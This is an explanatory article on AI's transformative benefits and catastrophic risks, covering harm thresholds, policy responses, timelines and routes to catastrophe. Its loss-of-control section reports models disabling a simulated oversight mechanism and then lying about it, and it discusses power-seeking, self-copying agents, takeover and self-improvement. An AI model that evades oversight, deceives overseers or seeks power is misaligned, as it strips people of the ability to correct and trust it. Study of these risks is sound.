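# Transformative Promise and Catastrophic Risk in AI: Arguments, Evidence and Government Responses

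## What is being claimed, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as understanding language, recognising images, writing software and making decisions. Many people who build, study or govern these systems believe that AI could bring unusually large benefits to medicine, science and the economy, but could also do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. Someone can believe such a catastrophe is possible and still think it unlikely, and even a small chance of so large a loss may be reason enough to act.

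Supporters of the claim include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They also include the heads of the companies that sell the most capable systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Campaign groups make the claim too, and legislators have written it into statutes. These supporters agree on little else, including what to do about it. The companies continue to build more capable models, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on AI "superintelligence" in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

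### How the claim reached governments

*Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly* in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It sketches scenarios in which fast progress in AI endangers democracy or feeds conflict between states. It argues that New Zealand, like other countries, needs policies to monitor, anticipate and reduce catastrophic and existential risks from new technologies while still realising AI's benefits. It makes a modest proposal for a dedicated policy capacity that could turn emerging research into options for New Zealand.

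The claim reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI, as well as Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree to it. The brevity worked, but the statement gives the most extreme outcome without a probability, date or mechanism, so people with quite different fears could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said at the time that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were also urgent risks.

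Governments took up the language within months. In an executive order signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden wrote that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislators found that AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. They also recorded a concern that, unless developers take care, advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

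A year later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks. The same day, he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for the most advanced models.

### The main terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides the fullest set of shared definitions. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or computer code, or operating a computer for a user. Narrow AI does one task, or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web pages or playing chess.

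Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Different models qualify each year, which makes the term awkward to use in law. California's SB 53 uses a fixed test, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later rounds of training. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether that threshold still identifies the models at the frontier.

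Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It is usually contrasted with misuse, where the system does what its user wants but the user wants something harmful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the simplest kind of misalignment, in which a system finds an unexpected way to score well on the goal its designers set, following the letter of their instructions but defeating the purpose. Whose intentions matter depends on the case. A chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking may meet its developer's targets but work against its users' interests. Loss of control is a much more serious condition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A system can be misaligned for years without this happening.

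Writers on the subject also sort harms by severity. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves civilisation able to recover, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Existential outcomes include extinction, a permanent dictatorship, and a world in which AI systems had permanently taken all important decisions out of human hands, even if nobody died. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similarly broad definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Estimates of existential risk should therefore be at least as high as estimates of extinction risk, and a reader comparing two percentages should check which risk each forecaster was estimating.

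"Systemic risk" causes more confusion than either, because it has two established meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for harms that follow from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption to the labour market or a gradual loss of people's ability to make their own choices. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a legal category for risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market or public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, the Safety Report would class that as malicious use, which it treats separately from systemic risk. Under the AI Act the same danger could be a systemic risk, and the company behind the model could have legal duties because of it.

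### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Definitions in words leave room for interpretation, so several bodies have put numbers on the worst outcomes. Their numbers are very far apart.

SB 53 sets the lowest threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the number at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff, and legislators later halved it. New York's own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, uses the same figures as SB 53, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

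OpenAI plans against what it calls "severe harm". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company defines this as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The third threshold comes from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the severity of 24 AI risks on a five-point scale. The top point, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

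The highest numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the definitions. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

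| Source and term | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident; only certain kinds of conduct by the model |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" harm | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm also counts |
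| Forecasting tournament, "catastrophic risk" | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million deaths | No threshold | Deaths within five years |
| Forecasting tournament, "extinction risk" | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | No threshold | None |

California's threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Delphi study's threshold is 1 million deaths, which is 20,000 times as many, and the tournament's is about 800 million deaths, or about 16 million times as many. Both ratios understate the difference in deaths, because California's 50 can include people who are seriously injured but not killed.

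Suppose a model gives a criminal group expert help in making a nerve agent, and the group kills 300 people with it. That is six times the death toll at which California's legislators would call an event a catastrophe. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, it would be "severe", one step below the top. The forecasting tournament would not count it as a catastrophe, because its threshold is the death of 10% of the people alive. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *the extinction tournament* points out that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history meets that threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 50 and 100 million people, perhaps 3 to 6% of everyone then alive.

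Readers of a headline probability need to know which of these events it refers to. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues attribute part of that gap to their own more lenient definition. The two groups also answered three years apart and may disagree about the risk itself, but the raw figures don't show how much of the gap comes from disagreement.

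The Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times that of California's SB 53, but its financial threshold is only 100 times as high. It is therefore much easier to imagine an AI-related event that passes the Delphi study's financial test, such as a very expensive failure of computer networks, than one that kills a million people. This means a 20% chance of "catastrophe" on that scale is not a 20% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have had one kind mainly in mind.

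Some definitions of catastrophe exclude certain harms, however large. SB 53 covers three kinds of conduct by a model: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of its developer or user. A hacking campaign that people direct closely, using AI as a tool, seems to fall outside all three. The law also expressly exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and mass unemployment would not qualify because it is not a single incident. In the tournament, a worldwide dictatorship that killed few people would not count as a catastrophe, though many writers on existential risk regard it as one of the worst possible outcomes.

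These numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. A legislature that wants early warning has reason to set a low threshold, while researchers who study threats to civilisation have reason to set a very high one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a way to make the risks of misuse, at least, more comparable. Each risk would be measured by its expected harm, which is roughly the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, counting only the harm that AI adds to what would have happened anyway. This would remove the argument over where to draw the line, but it would require credible probabilities for events that have never happened, which are especially hard to estimate.

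### Two meanings of superintelligence

The term "superintelligence" also needs care because its official meaning in the United States changed in 2026. Researchers have long used it for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the common definition, a stage at which machines surpass people in every domain. That would go beyond both today's systems and any future AI that only equals a human. Much of the argument about extinction concerns machines of this kind.

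On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The order, whose full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters.

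The law firm Arnold & Porter advised companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private parties. Agencies need not rewrite old regulations or contracts either, so both vocabularies now appear in federal documents. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

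The overlap in terms can mislead in both directions. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the White House has used the new term for America.gov, a portal that answers plain-language questions about government services. Sanders and Casar's proposal to ban "superintelligence," made six days before the order, targeted a single type of AI. A reader who applied the order's definition to the proposal would wrongly conclude that it would also ban the portal.

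## Why might one technology bring both great benefit and great harm?

Much of the case for AI's benefits and for its dangers doesn't depend on superintelligence in either sense. Both cases start from features of general-purpose AI, mostly the same ones. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is an influential academic statement of the combined argument. *Science* published the final version of this short paper in May 2024. Most of its 25 authors are computer scientists, but they include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, discusses many of the same issues with newer evidence.

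### Five premises

Bengio and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument depends mainly on five. One is that a general-purpose model has many uses, so an ability that helps one user do good may help another do harm. According to the Safety Report, advances in AI's scientific abilities have raised concern about biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. It is hard to leave out the dangerous ability without losing a beneficial one, since much of the same knowledge is useful for designing vaccines.

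AI is also cheap to copy. Training a leading model is expensive, but running another copy costs very little by comparison, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can replicate a system by the millions. Unlike an excellent doctor, a good diagnostic program can run in every clinic at once, but any flaw in it would then be in every clinic too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

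The third premise is that AI can act without supervision. Even careful developers may produce a misaligned system, because the rewards they use in training usually capture only part of what they want and the training examples never cover every situation the system will meet. An assistant that only answers questions can do limited damage with a badly specified goal, because a person decides whether to act on its answers. A system that browses, writes software and spends money has no such check. In 2023 Bengio and colleagues described AI's autonomy as limited. The Safety Report, published in February 2026, estimated that AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a human programmer up to about half an hour, compared with under 10 minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone well beyond that.

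Another reason is the speed of progress, which brings useful medicines sooner but also shortens the time legislators, hospitals and security teams have to adjust. Bengio and colleagues estimated that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. These estimates imply that the effective computation behind the largest models was growing roughly tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5). The researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level.

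Competition is the last premise. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Bengio and colleagues add that companies, governments and armies using AI might cut back on expensive human checking because those that kept it would fall behind. People could thus hand over important decisions to AI systems even if no system had schemed to get them. Competition also lowers prices and brings good products out sooner.

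Together, the premises support the view that AI could bring both very large benefits and very large harms. They do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, or whether defenders will gain as much from a new ability as attackers do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the exact ways extreme risks would arise. Electricity was also a general technology spread by competition, but in this argument AI differs because the technology itself might pursue goals. A reader who doubts that premise will find the rest much less alarming.

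In this argument, the benefits of AI also depend partly on managing its harms. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to help cure diseases and raise living standards if people manage it carefully and distribute it fairly. The Safety Report adds that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can erode trust and so slow the spread of useful systems. On this view, some spending on safety helps obtain the benefits, although the argument does not establish how much is needed.

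### Three measured benefits

The most careful evidence on AI's benefits comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

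Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. That is about one more cancer found for every 700 women screened, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The final analysis, by Gommers and colleagues, covered interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that AI was not more than 20% worse. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result narrowly met that standard. False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

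The trial supports a firm conclusion about radiologists' time and the number of cancers found, but it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have made the patient ill. Sánchez also describes a possible harm from relying on such tools. In one study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI may explain the fall.

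The Swedish software is narrow AI, so its success is weak evidence about general-purpose systems, which account for most of the danger in the argument. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of a general-purpose model in open-ended diagnosis. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not, while the model alone scored 92%. Far better models have since replaced GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between what a system can do and how busy professionals use it may well persist.

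Hurricane forecasting also relies on narrow AI, and here adoption was quick. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on records of almost 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so it is practical to run 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

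That comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, but the model has also done well in live use. In September, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) ranked the model's track forecasts above the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center for the season so far, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October conventional models at first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

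Forecasters still blend several models and make the final decision themselves. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief says one reason is that a single model's projection can change wildly from one run to the next. Jamaica Gleaner's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026) explains that sudden strengthening remains hard to predict because nobody has complete, detailed measurements of storms over the open ocean. DeepMind's model nevertheless improved intensity forecasts using surprisingly coarse data, and the company says it does not fully understand why.

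A better forecast reduces harm only as far as people can act on it. Hurricane Melissa killed dozens of people in Jamaica in October 2025, although one model had predicted the storm exactly right, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). DeepMind credits its model with helping the hurricane center warn Jamaica early. That warning may have saved lives, but DeepMind does not estimate how many.

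The third benefit comes from general-purpose AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Alpöge directed the search, and Claude made technical advances that went beyond his own knowledge of the mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that the proof fills roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

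The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a major advance in knowledge, and it clearly shows that general-purpose AI can produce results that were not in its training data. Its value outside mathematics is unknown. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check within a day whether an answer is right, and no comparable check exists for a new drug or school curriculum.

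### How fast is AI improving?

All five premises matter more if progress is fast, and there is a well-developed dispute about how fast it will be. In February 2026 the Safety Report concluded that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. On 10 November two groups published much more definite positions.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

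The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave the second half of 2027. A projection of the productivity gains reported by AI companies' staff gave mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

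These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from the companies. METR would not have been surprised by any true figure between 1.3 and 3, and the low end would remove much of the reason for the new forecast. The group has also made large revisions before. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to match people at most cognitive work, though its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by the end of the year the project had delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the group's timelines had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave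 less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred in November.

Revisions of this size suggest that the evidence constrains the date only loosely, though it is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it works only on the short timeline or only on the long one.

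Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the other position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that society will change at the same pace, because people and organisations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this case at length in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which is much like the picture that makes the premise about autonomy persuasive.

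The two camps disagree less about current progress than about what it will lead to. They disagree, for example, about whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI performance on the two. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering) offers some support for both sides. It uses the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. On programming tasks whose results are easy to check, the horizon is around 20 times as long as on METR's standard set. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's set. Together, these figures imply that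 AI can handle checkable tasks some 40 to 60 times as long as typical ones, a very large gap of the kind Kapoor and colleagues describe. But the author also takes the result as a reason to believe that progress this year has been faster. If AI companies can turn more of their research into checkable tasks, the gap may matter less to them than to a hospital or a court.

### Invention and adoption

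Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, it concerns work inside AI companies, and most benefits reach people only after institutions change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They therefore ask how regulators could make drug testing faster too.

Past a certain point, a more capable AI system helps less than a better process around it. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. AI that made discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3, while halving the testing time alone would cut it to 6.5.

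AI adoption so far is broad but often shallow. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the Safety Report. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Business Standard's August 2026 column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents.

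Slow adoption delays some of AI's harms less than it delays the benefits. A criminal can use a new system as soon as he has access to it, but a hospital first needs evidence, money, training and permission. Criminal misuse may therefore become a danger long before most of the benefits arrive. Other harms depend on adoption. Bengio and colleagues fear that people will gradually surrender decisions to AI, which can't happen in organisations that barely use it. In such cases, slow adoption gives people time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to strengthen society's ability to withstand AI-related harm, which they consider the most neglected defence. But institutions that are slow to adopt useful tools may be just as slow to adopt safeguards.

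Careful testing also takes time, and newer software can appear before the results are published. The Swedish mammography trial, which used version 1.7 of its software, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* had already compared a version 1.7 with a version 2.1 on Norwegian screening records. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one.

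## How could harm from AI reach a catastrophic scale?

Easy copying, autonomy, fast progress and competition may explain why people worry about AI, but they don't explain how a computer program could kill a million people. Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that writers tend to describe the danger vaguely and rarely trace the steps from a source of harm, through a triggering event, to the damage. Laying out these steps lets readers check whether anyone has observed each one. Four routes come up most often: people deliberately misuse AI, AI systems escape human control, a few rulers or companies use AI to gather power, or people gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work.

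### Deliberate misuse

Misuse of AI could lead to an attack in a few steps. A developer releases a model with a dangerous skill, someone with bad intentions gets access to it, and the model helps them overcome obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them.

For biological and chemical weapons, the early steps toward catastrophe are documented. Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report describes a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It also cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards. The later steps are inferred, because testing whether a model could take a novice all the way to a weapon might break the law or an arms treaty. Studies instead measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

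Experts dispute how far those results carry over. Some think most beginners will still fail to obtain equipment and controlled materials or to do difficult work by hand. Experts also disagree about whom AI helps. It could multiply the number of potential attackers if it works for beginners, but would hardly change that number if it mostly makes trained people quicker.

Chin compares this route with the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated equipment, yet the toll was below even California's low threshold for a catastrophe. Anthrax rarely spreads between people. An attack that killed millions would probably need an agent that kept spreading after its release, which adds a step to the chain.

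Every step of a cyberattack can take place on computers, so in principle an AI agent could carry one out without a human attacker. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use general-purpose AI, though according to the Safety Report, whose evidence stops at December 2025, it had mostly made familiar methods faster and larger in scale. Software can also do physical damage. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, reportedly put 1,000 centrifuges out of use, long before today's models existed.

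The step from damaged machines to mass death is inferred. In Chin's account, an attack cripples critical infrastructure or supply chains, or sets off a conflict between states. Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders is disputed, because the skill that finds flaws to exploit can also find flaws to repair. The Safety Report gives one reason to expect attackers to move first: unlike a criminal, a power company needs some assurance that a security tool is reliable before installing it.

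### Loss of control

This route does not require an attacker. The Safety Report lists three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems can undermine human control, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. The last condition depends on fairly ordinary decisions about what a system is allowed to access. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself to new machines, while a customer-service chatbot would have no means of doing so.

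Researchers have seen parts of the first two conditions in the laboratory. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Small systems easily learn unintended goals. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The Safety Report judged that the systems of 2025 could not combine such abilities reliably or sustain them for long in the real world. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which makes this judgment out of date.

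Everything after that is inference, and the final steps have the least support. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically don't explain how it would physically happen. To diagram one, Chin had to borrow from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones. Most writers argue instead that catastrophe is the default result once somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence, whatever method it uses. That argument depends almost entirely on a claim about the AI's motives.

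### Would an AI seek power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to think that AI systems might seek power. Whatever an agent's final goal, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown will usually help it achieve that goal. Power is therefore useful for many different goals, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily have benevolent goals.

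In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) retells an old illustration credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, turned the idea into an argument about what will happen by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives its six steps, roughly as follows:

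1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

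Few people would now dispute the second step, given the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are putting into data centres. Thorstad criticises steps 3 and 4, which both rely on instrumental convergence. He points out that power being useful to an agent does not imply that the agent will seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

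One defence of that strong claim starts from misalignment. Thorstad accepts that flawed training can leave a system with bad goals, but he points out that a system which slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned too. He argues that nobody has shown why such an error should grow until the system is willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals. The standard examples of misalignment come from very simple programs, such as one that had to keep tomatoes from looking dry and put a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, already well behind the best models, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

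That answer is evidence that the model knows what it should say, but weaker evidence of what a system does when its training rewards something else. The Safety Report describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers any better. This is far from catastrophe, but it happened in systems that can discuss honesty well.

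The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems in 2021 about agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, V*(s) is the most reward it can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has more power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

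A simplified case shows why shutdown is often not an agent's best option. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and pick any one of nine other outcomes. If the ten outcomes are assigned different values at random, carrying on is better nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

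Thorstad raises three objections to the power-seeking theorems. The simplest is that they define "power" as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is different from the kind of power that would threaten catastrophe. An agent devoted to saving whales would seek power in this sense as much as a tyrant would.

He also invents Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If 91 such states replace the single shutdown outcome in the simplified case, 91 shuffles in 100 favour going to Dreamland. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers could easily make almost any agent harmless by adding a Dreamland. But a sensible agent might notice that 91 ways of counting sheep amount to much the same thing as shutdown, in which case counting outcomes is not a good guide to what it would do.

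Thorstad's last objection seems the most damaging. Training does not choose values at random. He would help an old lady across the street, and adding to the list of crimes he could commit against her would not make him more likely to commit one. Experiments are needed to find out how often a certain kind of training produces agents with dangerous values, because a theorem about every conceivable set of values cannot settle that question.

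The best available reply to Thorstad's paper appeared a year before it and so does not answer it directly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) developed a formal account and concluded that the convergence claim has "at least an element of truth". He concedes that the claim may have little predictive value, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing its goals. But it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

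If Tarsney is right, the argument has little bearing on an office assistant and more on a system that could plausibly overpower everyone. His result is still compatible with Thorstad's bank example, since an agent may see that total power would serve its goals but care too much about something else to take it. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove their conclusion, not that AI is safe.

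### Recursive self-improvement

An AI would be more likely to be able to gain near-absolute power if its abilities grew very quickly, and recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation of how that could happen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better AI that can help even more. In the simplest case, a system writes better code or designs better chips for its successor. It might also produce better training data, or many copies of it might divide the work like specialists in a firm.

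In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could design better machines and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines self-improvement to include both an AI that rewrites its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

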